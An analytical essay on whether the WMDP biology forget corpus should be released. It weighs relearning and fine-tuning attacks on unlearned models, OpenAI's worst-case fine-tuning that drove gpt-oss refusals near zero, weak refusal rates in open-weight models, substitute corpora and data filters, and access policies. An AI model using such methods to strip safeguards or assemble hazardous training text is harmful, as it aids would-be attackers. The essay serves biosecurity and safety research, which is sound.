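With 122 questions and an accuracy near Zephyr's 64%, the standard error is about 4.3 points, so the margin of error is eight or nine points either way. The private score could differ from the public one by several points without the test detecting it.

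A bigger problem is that Li and colleagues tested only one model, Zephyr, before and after applying RMU. RMU is a blunt method that also reduced Zephyr's score on an ordinary virology exam to chance, so by the same reasoning that exam would be a good proxy for the sensitive questions too. To show that WMDP tracks hazardous knowledge better than any other virology test, they would need to test many models with different strengths. The private questions were also written through the same process as the public ones, so their correct answers may well tend to be long too.

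The test also covered only removing knowledge, whereas the worry about forget corpora is that they might raise a model's score. Nobody seems to have reported whether a model that improves on the public questions through fine-tuning also improves on the private ones. This would be fairly easy to check. Whoever holds the private questions could run O'Brien and colleagues' public models on them before and after fine-tuning on the forget corpus, and would need to publish only the scores.

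### From correct answers to practical help

Models often do much worse when a question doesn't look like a test question. For example, Hu and colleagues found that relearning restored most of an RMU model's multiple-choice score but hardly improved its written answers.

Researchers at RAND, a research institute, found something similar in much stronger models. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could choose and operate specialised biology software. When the question described a function and asked for the right tool, many of the seven agents scored around 80%, according to the newsletter *Five Things (July 2, 2026)*. All seven were less accurate when the same question was part of a realistic biological task. The agents presumably knew as much about the tools as before, but had to work out which part of that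 knowledge was relevant. Even so, Lee and colleagues think that the agents' ability to begin using such tools could make expertise less of a barrier.

How much a good answer helps also depends on who reads it. In April 2026, three virologists and microbiologists at SecureBio spent about 22 hours talking with two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5, a closed OpenAI model. They judged that its refusal to give practical detail probably limited how much it helped novices, but that its high-level advice might still help experienced people. They also found that it misread a published paper and kept repeating the false conclusion until an expert pointed out the error, which a novice probably couldn't have done.

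Experiments with human participants come closest to measuring practical help. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), 527 non-experts used a model to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and 67 specialists judged the plans. The study recommends recruiting people who resemble plausible attackers and giving them realistic limits on resources. Nobody carried out the plans, so the study measured only how good they seemed to specialists. Text conveys hands-on laboratory skill poorly, and a plan that impresses a specialist may still fail because the person following it lacks that skill.

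The same design could measure what a forget corpus adds. One group would use an open-weight model without refusals, and another would use the same model after training on the corpus. This would be expensive, and the fine-tuned model might itself be dangerous, which may be why nobody appears to have tried it on this scale.

### What open-weight models already know

Even the unfiltered model in O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment scored only 52.8% on WMDP biology. Three models that anyone could download scored higher. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is only slightly larger than the unfiltered model, scored 72.4%, and Li and colleagues had already measured 75.3% for Yi-34B and 74.8% for Mixtral-8x7B in 2024.

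Fine-tuning has less room to improve models like these. Che and colleagues' attacks raised the score of an ordinary Llama 3 8B by only one point. Those attacks used little text, so fine-tuning on thousands of papers might raise it more, but a model that already answers three quarters of the questions correctly can gain at most the remaining quarter.

WMDP says little about the strongest models of 2026. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative and that recent progress has been mainly on the difficult ones. SecureBio has written several harder tests, and gave four of them to the later of its two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5:

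| Test | Subject | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Troubleshooting virology experiments | 52.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Essential laboratory methods | 56.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work on selected pathogens | 64.7% |
| World Class Bio | Knowledge that only a handful of experts have | 53.2% |

These scores are very high for a human, though they look modest. On the virology test, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. GPT-5.5 scored higher than every expert who had taken that test.

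GPT-5.5 is a closed model, but open-weight models aren't far behind. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* puts the gap at around four months. It doesn't explain how, and the figure may describe general ability, since the newsletter *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* reports the same gap on Epoch AI's general index. Digital Today reports a longer estimate from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which placed DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, about eight months behind the best models and close to GPT-5.

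If gaps of this size hold for biology, the best open-weight models should have reached GPT-5.5's level between August and December 2026. That is an extrapolation, but there is also some direct evidence. *Five Things* (2026), a biodefence newsletter by a different writer, describes what is apparently RAND's tool study and reports that GLM-5.1, an open-weight model, was the most successful at the study's tasks. This result somewhat overstates GLM-5.1's relative ability, because Anthropic's models refused most of the tasks.

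Refusals are already a weak obstacle in open-weight models. SecureBio's BioTIER test includes 398 prompts that SecureBio thinks models should refuse, at least when they come from the general public. Among the 52 models SecureBio tested, even the most cautious open-weight model refused fewer than half of these prompts. An attacker may therefore not need to fine-tune such a model, or find a corpus for doing so, to get past its refusals.

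A collection of published papers probably wouldn't help a model at this level much. The questions it still gets wrong are often about why an experiment failed, while papers mostly describe experiments that worked. The writers of the virology test also tried to choose questions whose answers aren't on the internet. The forget corpus might help with World Class Bio, because some rare knowledge could be in specialist papers that a model has seen once or never. But a search tool might help too, and the corpus covers only a small part of biology.

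### Training on virology papers in 2023

Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, ran an early experiment that resembles training on a forget corpus. They started with Llama-2-70B, the largest model with public weights at the time, and a version that other developers had fine-tuned to remove its refusals. They trained this second version further on journal articles from a PubMed search about the 1918 influenza virus.

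Seventeen people, ranging from novices to graduate students in synthetic biology, then spent one to three hours using the original and uncensored models to try to work out how someone might obtain the 1918 virus. The team chose this virus partly because most people now have some immunity to its descendants, so it would probably not spread if released.

No participant found all the necessary information, though one came very close. Almost all participants found the uncensored model much more helpful than the original, which refused nearly every openly malicious request. However, the extra training on virology papers, which cost about $20, did not appreciably improve the model's accuracy or capabilities.

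This is probably the most direct published evidence on whether papers like those in the WMDP corpus make a capable model more dangerous, and it suggests that they don't. But the evidence is very thin. Gopal and colleagues report the result in one sentence, without scores, and don't say how many papers they used. They trained a small set of added weights and left the original ones unchanged, which may teach a model fewer facts than training all its weights. Llama 2 may also have already been trained on some of the papers.

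The experiment doesn't measure practical help well either. Participants could search the web, and no group had only the web, so the results don't show how much even the uncensored model added. That model also made up citations and facts, which wasted a lot of their time. The team's own researchers could get the key information from it in half an hour, but only because they could recognise and ignore its mistakes.

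Four of the nine authors, including Esvelt, later coauthored WMDP. So when the WMDP team restricted the biology corpus, some of its members presumably knew that training on similar papers had once added little. They may have expected better models or better training methods to change that.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

A much larger attempt came in August 2025, when OpenAI was deciding whether to release gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity before anyone else could. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but not enough to train such a model from scratch.

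They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, instead of training it to predict the next word in documents. Rewarding compliance with harmful requests brought refusals close to zero. For biology, they also trained the model to browse the web while it worked. Their data included the WMDP biology and chemistry sets (presumably the questions, since WMDP has no chemistry corpus), other question sets, and laboratory protocols with deliberate errors for the model to find.

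They compared the fine-tuned model with OpenAI's closed model o3, with its refusals removed, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. On four of OpenAI's own biology tests, the fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the other three. On four SecureBio tests, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. It remained worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols, even though the team had made training data for that task.

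Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from browsing. The clearest example is a set of written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned one scored above the expert baseline of 20%. A model that refuses every question scores zero regardless of its capability, so the gap between the two scores doesn't show how much capability fine-tuning added.

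Fine-tuning did even less in cybersecurity. The team trained the model on 264 hacking challenges, and its score on a separate set of professional challenges rose only slightly, within the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, every model failed completely unless it got hints. The models often used time and tools poorly and gave up on promising approaches too early. Training on text about hacking, such as the WMDP cybersecurity corpus, would probably not have fixed these problems. AI agents have improved a great deal since 2025, so missing knowledge might now cause a larger share of their failures.

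OpenAI's internal safety advisory group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach the company's "High" risk level, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). In biology, that level means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI wanted to release the model, so it had an interest in this conclusion. But the comparison with other open-weight models was, if anything, biased against gpt-oss, because the team didn't fine-tune the others and so probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them.

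Wallace and colleagues judged the marginal risk to be small because other open-weight models were already about as capable. They also warned that a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any one of them standing out. A forget corpus differs somewhat, because the same papers add less to open-weight models as those models get better at biology. The corpus may therefore matter less and less while the overall danger grows.

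One comparison in the study bears more directly on training text. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the pre-training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the text from several other biology datasets. It did not make the same reduction for its closed model o4-mini. After the team removed refusals from both models, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict. Wallace and colleagues suggest that training gpt-oss on more biology text might therefore give an attacker few quick gains. This is only weak evidence, because halving the text is very different from removing it, and the two models may differ in other ways.

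They didn't test the obvious attack, training gpt-oss on the documents that the filter removed, though they acknowledge that it might produce further gains. This would be the most informative experiment on forget corpora because it would combine a strong model, text that its developer deliberately withheld, and tests closer to practical work than WMDP. No study from 2026 appears to have done it with a leading open-weight language model.

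## Whether an attacker needs the official corpus

To teach hazardous biology to a model that lacks it, an attacker needs computing power, some skill in training models, and suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues think the text may become the hardest of these to get because, they argue, anyone who can run a short fine-tuning attack almost certainly has the hardware, code and expertise to run a much longer one at little extra cost, while more good text is harder to find. If they are right, restricting the official biology corpus could deny an attacker what is hardest to get, but only if other text wouldn't work just as well.

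### What good text costs

O'Brien and colleagues argue that good text is expensive. They say the WMDP datasets and evaluations cost over $200,000 to make, and infer that collecting good fine-tuning data could cost tens of thousands of dollars and take a lot of expert help.

But Li and colleagues give that figure as the cost of developing the 3,668 questions, and don't give any cost for the corpora. About $55 a question is believable, since specialists had to work out how an attacker might use AI, write questions with plausible wrong answers, and have other experts check them. Collecting existing papers for a corpus is a different kind of work.

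Even if the figure did include the corpora, biology's share, in proportion to its number of questions, would be about $69,000. Spending all of that on choosing the 24,453 papers in the forget corpus, and nothing on the questions, would come to less than $3 per paper, or under two minutes of an expert's time at $100 an hour. So either experts didn't read most of the papers, or the figure doesn't include the budget for reading them.

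The work of writing the questions overlaps somewhat with the work of building the forget corpus. The question writers had to find and read papers, and the corpus includes the ones they used. An attacker who wanted to reproduce the corpus would have to repeat some of that work, though it's unclear how much.

Zhu and colleagues similarly write that curating a forget set to remove hazardous knowledge may cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and cite the WMDP paper. Zhu is also a coauthor of WMDP and may know of costs that the paper doesn't mention, but on the published evidence the estimate has the same problem.

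O'Brien and colleagues have a better argument, which doesn't depend on the $200,000. They describe the WMDP biology data as a fairly harmless proxy, and suggest that it may be much harder to find people with the expertise to compile a truly dangerous dataset. That seems plausible, but it concerns text that the WMDP team didn't collect, and restricting the official corpus doesn't make that text scarcer. They also acknowledge that nobody understands very well how the effort put into such a dataset affects the results of fine-tuning on it.

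### Substitutes that researchers have made

Unlearning researchers also want substitutes, because the official biology corpus is gated and awkward to use, and most subjects have no official corpus.

An attacker could take text from an existing public dataset. The TAR team, whose unlearning method is designed to resist fine-tuning, made Pile-Bio from the Pile, a large public collection of text for training language models. Sondej and colleagues later used Pile-Bio to test MUDMAN. In that test, a model trained on Pile-Bio without any unlearning scored 43.5% on the WMDP biology questions. That score alone doesn't show whether Pile-Bio taught the model anything, because it would have to be compared with the model's score before the training. Pile-Bio also covers molecular biology in general, so much of it probably has little to do with the topics of the WMDP questions.

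For cybersecurity, the TAR team used write-ups from capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into deliberately vulnerable systems and often publish explanations of how they did it. According to Zhu and colleagues, the TAR team scraped relevant sources and filtered the text by length or keywords, which takes much less work than the WMDP team's approach.

Zhu and colleagues compared these write-ups and the official corpora with three substitutes of their own, each needing little more than a subject's name. For the simplest, they asked GPT-4o-mini, a small closed model from OpenAI, to list key facts about a keyword. For the second, they had the same model pick out relevant passages from the Pile and another public training dataset.

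The third substitute imitates a textbook. GPT-4o-mini divided the subject into 10 subfields and listed points to cover in each, for readers from elementary school pupils to PhD students. It then wrote five chapters on every point, 4,000 in total. Zhu and colleagues split the chapters into sentences and kept the 20,000 longest.

The table shows how two open-weight models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, scored on the WMDP questions after RMU unlearning with each text as the forget corpus. A lower score means more forgetting, and 25% is chance. Scores are averaged over the three settings that best balanced forgetting against keeping general ability.

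| Forget corpus | Mistral, biology | Llama 3, biology | Mistral, cybersecurity | Llama 3, cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 71.0% | 41.5% | about 47% |
| Official corpus | 30.9% | 27.8% | 24.4% | 24.0% |
| Generated textbook | 30.9% | 49.2% | 24.4% | 26.6% |
| Passages chosen by a model | 31.7% | 56.7% | 26.6% | 46.7% |
| Facts from a keyword | 45.7% | 71.2% | 23.0% | 39.9% |
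| Contest write-ups | – | – | 27.0% | 27.0% |

How much knowledge a substitute removes depends a lot on the model as well as the text. The generated textbook matched the official corpora on Mistral but removed only about half as much biology knowledge from Llama 3. The other substitutes were even less consistent. The keyword facts removed more cybersecurity knowledge from Mistral than the official corpus did, yet had no effect on Llama 3's biology knowledge.

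Unlearning with the contest write-ups severely damaged the models' mathematical ability, although the results in the table look reasonable. Mistral's score on a test of school mathematics problems fell from 50.2% to 4.5%, and Llama 3's fell from 75.3% to 1.8%. With the official corpus, the same scores fell only to 48.2% and 51.8%. This is probably because the write-ups contain a lot of code and calculation, so RMU disrupted those too.

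### Good text for forgetting may be poor text for teaching

These results measure only how well each text removes knowledge. There is little reason to expect the texts to rank the same by how well they teach. For example, the contest write-ups were a poor choice for unlearning, but a student of hacking would want their step-by-step explanations of how someone broke into a system.

In a harmless experiment, Zhu and colleagues tried to remove knowledge of the Harry Potter novels from Mistral, using either excerpts from the novels or a textbook about them that GPT-4o-mini had generated. With one unlearning method, the excerpts lowered the model's score on a Harry Potter quiz from 71.7% to 53.9%, while the textbook lowered it to 36.0%. The textbook's better performance in unlearning doesn't show that it is a better way to learn what happens in the books.

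A model would probably learn little from the generated biology textbook. If its sentences average 50 tokens, it has about a million tokens, less than 1% of the official corpus, and some of it is written for children. Cutting the chapters into separate sentences also removes the explanations that connect them. That may not matter for RMU, but it would matter for training a model on the subject.

Zhu and colleagues also asked two large language models which of two samples was more relevant to the subject. In biology, both models usually chose the generated textbook over the official papers. But they were judging relevance to "biosecurity", and a sentence written in response to that word will often seem more relevant to it than the opening of a paper about a viral protein, even though the paper may contain more that a model could learn.

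A generated corpus is also limited by its generator's knowledge and refusals, but this hardly matters for unlearning. Zhu and colleagues used Mistral to generate its own forget set, which worked about as well as the one from GPT-4o-mini, or better. Text that a model could have generated itself seems to be enough to locate its knowledge of a subject, whereas teaching the model requires text with information it lacks.

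An attacker without the official corpus could try using a model that has the relevant knowledge to generate training text for one that lacks it. But if the first model will output that knowledge, the attacker could ask it questions directly. Training a second model on its output adds work and probably loses some of the content. The training text would also contain the first model's mistakes, which an attacker who needed the text probably couldn't spot.

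This limit doesn't apply when a model rewrites existing documents, because the documents supply the facts. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* used a model to turn samples of the official corpora into questions and answers. The paper suggests that the original forget and retain texts may differ in many superficial ways, so that an unlearning method can learn to tell them apart without removing much knowledge. It used both the original and rewritten versions in relearning attacks, but reported only the most effective attack on each model, so it isn't clear which version was better at restoring knowledge. Someone still needs the official corpus to make the rewritten text, so it isn't an independent substitute.

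The public WMDP questions are another source of facts. To make the paraphrases for RepSelect, Sondej and colleagues chose 189 biology questions with short answers and had GPT-4.1 write 20 simple sentences stating the fact behind each one. They used only three sentences per question because adding more made unlearning worse. The resulting forget corpus is very concentrated but covers only 189 facts, all from questions that experts had already screened.

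Sondej and colleagues advise designers of future forget corpora to include only essentially harmful text, as they did, because any other text adds to the damage unlearning does. This is good advice for unlearning, but following it makes the dual-use problem worse. The official biology corpus is probably hard to misuse partly because so little of its text is harmful. A forget corpus built on their advice from facts more dangerous than those in WMDP would amount to a concise summary of those facts.

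Researchers could test the substitutes directly with a fairly simple experiment. They could start with a model that has never learned the subject, such as one of the filtered models O'Brien and colleagues released, train separate copies on the official corpus and on each substitute, and compare what the copies learned. Nobody seems to have done this. WMDP scores alone would not be enough for the comparison, because training on deliberately falsified versions of the papers also tended to raise them.

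### The corpus as a guide to other text

An attacker could also train a program on the forget corpus to find similar documents, because the corpus records thousands of judgements about which papers are relevant. Developers who filter their training data need the same kind of program, and O'Brien and colleagues built theirs largely from the WMDP corpora.

Their filter has two parts. The first is a list of technical terms that a language model extracted from the forget corpus. The team compared how often each term appeared in the forget and retain corpora, and removed terms too common in general biology by keeping only those for which forget papers made up at least 40% of the occurrences. Li and colleagues hadn't published the keywords they used to separate the two biology corpora, but access to both corpora let another team produce a list that serves a similar purpose.

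The second part is the classifier, which O'Brien and colleagues trained on 198,184 documents, about a third of them on the hazardous subject. Of these hazardous-subject documents, only 15,231 were original papers from the forget corpus. Most of the rest were the same papers after a small language model had rewritten them as lectures, articles or exams, because a classifier trained only on research papers might miss the subject on an ordinary web page. Another 6,485 were web documents that a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, had labelled as relevant.

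The labels on the original papers show only whether each paper was in the forget or the retain corpus. O'Brien and colleagues call them expert labels, which may be too generous, because it is unclear how many of the papers an expert looked at. The classifier therefore learned to recognise papers like those the WMDP team collected, which is not the same as recognising dangerous papers.

The filter removes documents from a developer's training data, but someone else could run it and keep the documents it flags. O'Brien and colleagues seem to have had this in mind. They released their code and models and printed a sample of the terms, but as a precaution they didn't release the documents the filter had removed.

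This was sensible, because those documents may be better teaching material than the forget corpus. Training on them gave the team's baseline model a lead that the filtered models didn't make up with two passes through the forget corpus. There are also far more of the removed documents. Even the narrowest version of the filter removed nearly four million web documents in the first stage of training. If they were of average length, they contained about 30 times as much text as the forget corpus.

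Withholding the removed documents achieves little if the filter and the original data are both available, because anyone with enough computing power can run the filter on the data. Training the classifier took about a five-thousandth of the computation needed to train one of the language models. Applying the whole filter to the training data took a day and a half on 80 GPUs, which would cost a few thousand dollars to rent. That is much more than the roughly $50 a fine-tuning run costs in computing, but a well-funded attacker could afford it.

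The filter is less useful for collecting text than for removing it. A developer who wants to be safe can accept discarding a lot of harmless text, so O'Brien and colleagues designed their filter to miss as little as possible. As a result, when they tested its list of terms on a mixture of WMDP text and web documents, 56% of what the list flagged was irrelevant. Someone collecting text could apply the classifier more strictly to get a cleaner set, but would miss more. Neither the list nor the classifier identifies which documents contain something an attacker could use.

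An attacker could also build a filter without the official corpus. O'Brien and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B label about 75,000 web documents from a written prompt alone, though they used WMDP text to refine the prompt. Zhu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini in a similar way, and Li and colleagues used Mixtral to rate the cybersecurity passages. But the passages GPT-4o-mini picked were much less effective than the official corpora at making Llama 3 forget. This may mean that the official selection is better, or only that research papers suit RMU. Newer models would probably choose more accurately than any of these three.

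### Two kinds of attacker

How much an attacker needs the official corpus depends mostly on whether they can search the scientific literature competently. Someone who can doesn't need it much, because they would know which subfields matter and could quickly discard most of what a search returned. They might even end up with a more useful collection, since the official one covers a benchmark's topics rather than a particular plan. Restricting the corpus would probably delay them by a few days or weeks. They could also read the papers themselves, so they would have less use for a model trained on those papers.

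The restriction is a bigger obstacle for someone who knows how to fine-tune a model but can't tell a useful virology paper from a useless one. The official corpus would give this person a selection they couldn't make themselves. The substitutes are worse for them because Pile-Bio is too general, the paraphrased questions cover too little, and a generated textbook may contain errors they wouldn't notice. For this attacker, O'Brien and colleagues may well be right that text is the bottleneck, even though the cost figure they cite doesn't show it.

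This attacker could still ask a language model to choose the papers. But a model that can identify the important papers in a field can probably explain much of their content, so asking it for help directly would be easier than training another model. The official corpus would be most valuable to someone who can train models but knows little biology and has no access to a capable model that can already answer questions about the subject. Few people can be in that position while such models are free to download. Those few would also have trouble using the fine-tuned model, because they couldn't tell when its answers were wrong.

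## Ways to release a forget corpus and what each costs research

The official biology corpus would help few attackers, but researchers who build and test safeguards have several uses for it. A good release policy would hinder attackers without delaying researchers, so its design depends on what researchers need the text for.

### What researchers gain from a shared corpus

A shared corpus lets researchers compare unlearning methods. If two teams remove the same subject with the same text, any difference in their results probably comes from the methods. Another reason to use WMDP, according to *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025), is that models have already learned its subjects. Other benchmarks, such as TOFU and MUSE, require researchers to train a model on the material before removing it, and this extra training can itself damage the model's general ability.

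Showing that a strong open-weight safeguard holds takes much more text than breaking a weak one. O'Brien and colleagues write that earlier tamper-resistant methods failed within several hundred steps of fine-tuning. Their attack on the filtered models used more distinct examples than any of the ten earlier studies they compared it with. With only a few hundred passages, they couldn't have told whether filtering resists fine-tuning or they had run out of text.

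A corpus also gives developers examples for building filters. Jassi Pannu, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins, says in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that no expert-backed guidance exists on which data pose meaningful risks, so some developers make their best guess and leave out viral data. O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP as their target, so they didn't have to define hazardous biology themselves. This saves a lot of work, but any mistakes the WMDP team made in choosing papers carry over into the filter.

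### Results that look comparable

Researchers use many different texts to remove biology knowledge from models. *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (2025) uses the official papers, while *EvoMU* and *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* use the benchmark questions. The second of these papers preserves other knowledge with Wikidata, a database of facts, whereas most teams use Wikitext. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) includes a test with Wikipedia's biology articles, and keeps irrelevant ones, such as biographies of biologists, to see how methods handle untidy data.

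Many of these papers still report scores on the same WMDP questions. If one team lowers a model's score to 30% and another lowers it to 45%, the first team may have a better method, a more suitable forget corpus, or a model trained to fail the test questions. When Zhu and colleagues compared the official corpora with substitutes, the results varied with the choice of text.

Researchers also replace the cybersecurity corpus, which anyone could download in 2024, so restricted access is probably not the main cause of this variety. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* describes using other datasets with WMDP as common practice. Some of the confusion would remain even if everyone used the official text, since *SHRED* suggests that the poor match between the corpora and the benchmark questions helps explain why unlearning methods' results differ so much.

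*On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* leaves out the WMDP chemistry questions because nobody had published a chemistry forget corpus. The WMDP team never made one, but making one and withholding it would have had the same effect on outside researchers.

### What a gate does

Hugging Face's *Gated datasets* documentation describes two kinds of gate. Under automatic approval, the default, anyone with an account gets the files as soon as they agree to share their username and email address. Under manual approval, the publisher accepts or rejects each request, and a rejected user can't apply again. Publishers can also ask for more information, such as the applicant's country or intended use, and add a checkbox for accepting conditions. Access goes to individuals, so every member of a research group has to apply.

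Either kind of gate identifies users, at least nominally, because the publisher can download a list of their names, email addresses and request times. Manual approval also adds a delay. The publisher can require users to promise not to redistribute the data. If someone breaks that promise, the publisher can block their account, which stops further downloads but doesn't affect copies they already have.

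Hugging Face lists early access to research data, before a wider release, as a common use of gates. A gate is good enough for that because a leak does little harm, but it's a much weaker control on hazardous text. A reviewer may be able to confirm that an applicant works at a university, but not what the applicant intends to do with the papers. Even a sincere applicant may change their mind or have their computer hacked.

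A promise not to share the dataset also doesn't clearly cover text derived from it, such as a list of terms extracted from the biology papers. Researchers have rewritten the papers as lectures and exams, and turned samples of them into questions and answers. A publisher could extend the promise to everything made from the corpus, but this would also prevent useful releases. For example, O'Brien and colleagues published two models that they had trained on deliberately falsified versions of the papers, which let other people study why the false text failed to suppress the models' knowledge.

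### Proposals for tiered access to pathogen data

Several proposals from 2026 would control some biological data more strictly than this. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) divides data into five Biosecurity Data Levels. The lowest level has no restrictions and covers the vast majority of biological data. The other four cover data on viruses, from ordinary genetic sequences up to measurements of changes that make a potential pandemic virus more dangerous. Conditions tighten with each level, from basic managed access to proof of identity, approval of the intended use, and advance screening.

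A corpus of research papers would almost certainly be unrestricted under this scheme. The examples of restricted data are sequences, protein structures, laboratory measurements and similar data, and everything else falls into the lowest level. The rules would also apply only to newly created data, and the WMDP papers are already public. A little doubt remains because the scheme defines each level by what an AI system could learn from the data, and a paper can report a measurement in prose. But Bloomfield and colleagues want narrow definitions that leave little to judgement, so the lists of data types would presumably determine a paper's level.

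Their reasoning is still close to the argument for restricting the biology corpus. They suggest that controlling the data needed to fine-tune a model for harm would reduce the worry about releasing models openly. The argument is most convincing for unpublished data that are expensive to produce. When a corpus consists of papers that anyone can find on PubMed, restricting it hides only which papers were selected.

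Some of their technical controls also suit a database better than a forget corpus. Limits on download speed and alerts for unusual activity are useful when people return for small amounts of data, but someone training a model needs to download the whole corpus only once. Watermarks (hidden marks that show whose copy leaked) would be more relevant. But Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that watermarks are hard to preserve through editing, and a language model can easily reword a paper.

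The other proposals don't clearly extend to scientific text either. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), an article in *Science*, proposes restricting only a narrow set of pathogen data, keeping access open in almost all fields, and having governments regularly reassess the restrictions. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, concerns software and models.

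A memo from EBRC (2026), a US engineering biology consortium, comes closest to the worry about compilation. It warns that individually low-risk records could, in combination, help someone reconstruct a pathogen's characteristics, and that gathering datasets together without tiered controls gives bad actors a single target. The memo is about the US government's biological datasets. The same reasoning could apply to a collection of papers, but with less force, because the papers remain searchable in one place whether or not anyone compiles them.

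Restricting a forget corpus would hardly affect the response to an outbreak, because doctors and vaccine developers would still have the original papers. Critics of tiered access do worry about emergencies. In the blog post *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a University of Virginia researcher who admires the proposals asks how Biosecurity Data Levels would have worked early in the pandemic. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, though officials would have to recognise the outbreak first.

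### The release options compared

A publisher can address different premises of the argument for restriction, depending on how it releases the text:

| Option | Premise it addresses | Research it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Open release | Assumes the papers are harmless or easy to replace | None |
| Registration | Keeps the cost of restriction tolerable, but stops few attackers | Almost none |
| Vetted access | Keeps the corpus from more attackers, at a higher cost | Work by people without credentials, and quick checks of published results |
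| Identifiers without text | Makes equally good text only slightly harder to get | Little, though teams may end up with different papers |
| Custodian who runs others' methods | Keeps both the text and models trained on it from attackers | Reading the papers and examining models trained on them |
| Harmless subjects | Removes the harmful knowledge | Tests on the hazardous subject |
| No release | Keeps the corpus from attackers at the highest cost | All outside work with the corpus |

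The case for open release is strong if the papers add little to what attackers already have. Restricting access would then protect little and would burden people trying to make models safer. Open release also lets outsiders check claims they would otherwise have to take on trust. O'Brien and colleagues argue that private companies have the computing power to study data filtering but keep the details secret because of competition and the risk of copyright lawsuits. Public research can fill this gap only if other people can get the materials.

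Caution also keeps options open, because a publisher can release a gated corpus openly later but can't take back an open release. Future models may learn much more from the same papers than today's do, and nobody knows how much more. Requiring registration preserves some of this choice with almost no burden on research. Pannu takes a similar view of the biological data she wants to control. She told Axios that legitimate researchers should have access, but that people shouldn't post the data where nobody can track the downloads. But the value of waiting depends on someone reviewing the decision. The WMDP team gave no reason for its restriction, so it is hard to say what would justify ending it.

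Vetting could turn away some attackers whom a request form alone would not stop, but it could also become slow and unfair. Bloomfield and colleagues describe committees at the US National Institutes of Health that can take months to consider requests for genetic data, and whose decisions scientists have criticised as arbitrary and found hard to appeal. They recommend guaranteed deadlines and a neutral appeals process. A small organisation with one dataset could hardly fund these, and would probably favour applicants from familiar institutions instead, which would hurt students and independent researchers most.

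Publishers could hinder research less by releasing a small sample more freely than the whole corpus. *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* uses 800 passages of 512 tokens each in its RMU experiments, which is about 0.3% of the biology corpus. A sample that size would be enough for much unlearning research, but far too small for the kind of fine-tuning that failed to bring filtered models up to the baseline. It could still restore knowledge to an unlearned model, but so can text that is already public. Only people who test strong safeguards or build filters would then need to apply for the rest.

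Publishing only a list of PubMed identifiers would address copyright concerns much better than misuse concerns, because the list reveals which papers were selected. Hashing the identifiers with a standard public function wouldn't hide the selection, since anyone could hash all of PubMed's identifiers the same way and look for matches.

A custodian would offer more protection than any of these gates while still allowing research. Bloomfield and colleagues describe secure environments, such as OpenSAFELY for English health records, in which approved users send their code to the data and take away only results that someone has checked. For a forget corpus, a team would submit a model and a method, and the custodian would run the experiment and return the scores. The custodian might also return an unlearned model, but not a model fine-tuned on the papers, since that model could contain the knowledge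 the restriction protects.

Bloomfield and colleagues concede that such environments have not yet been proven for large AI training runs. Experiments with a forget corpus are much smaller. Each full fine-tuning attack by O'Brien and colleagues took about 17 hours on two GPUs. That much computing costs roughly $50, so a custodian could run a hundred attacks for about $5,000. Staff to check the code and the results would cost much more. Researchers would also lose the chance to browse the papers, which is often how people find problems. The coincidental matches in *SHRED*, for instance, were noticed only on closer inspection.

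A forget corpus on a harmless subject needs no access restrictions. Anyone can publish economics textbooks, Wikipedia's biology articles or general medical papers for this purpose, and anyone can repeat the attacks. Glarou and Jaggi chose medicine because even small models measurably learn it, and because it is closely related to biology, which a good method should leave intact. A test on a harmless subject can reveal a weak safeguard as well as a test on a hazardous subject could.

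A harmless stand-in corpus is less useful for showing that a safeguard would work on a hazardous subject. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that removing Wikipedia biology is only a stand-in for removing knowledge about weapons. Biology made up about 4% of their training text, which they think is probably more than a hazardous subject would make up. Stand-ins also can't show whether a method can separate dangerous virology from the ordinary kind, which RMU failed to do. Researchers could develop methods on harmless subjects and use the restricted corpus only for the final tests, so far fewer people would need it.

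Withholding a corpus completely makes sense only if the text is too dangerous for even a custodian to hold for others, or if nobody can pay for a custodian. Withholding would be hard to justify for the WMDP papers, but might be right for a corpus that experts wrote to summarise the most dangerous knowledge in a field.

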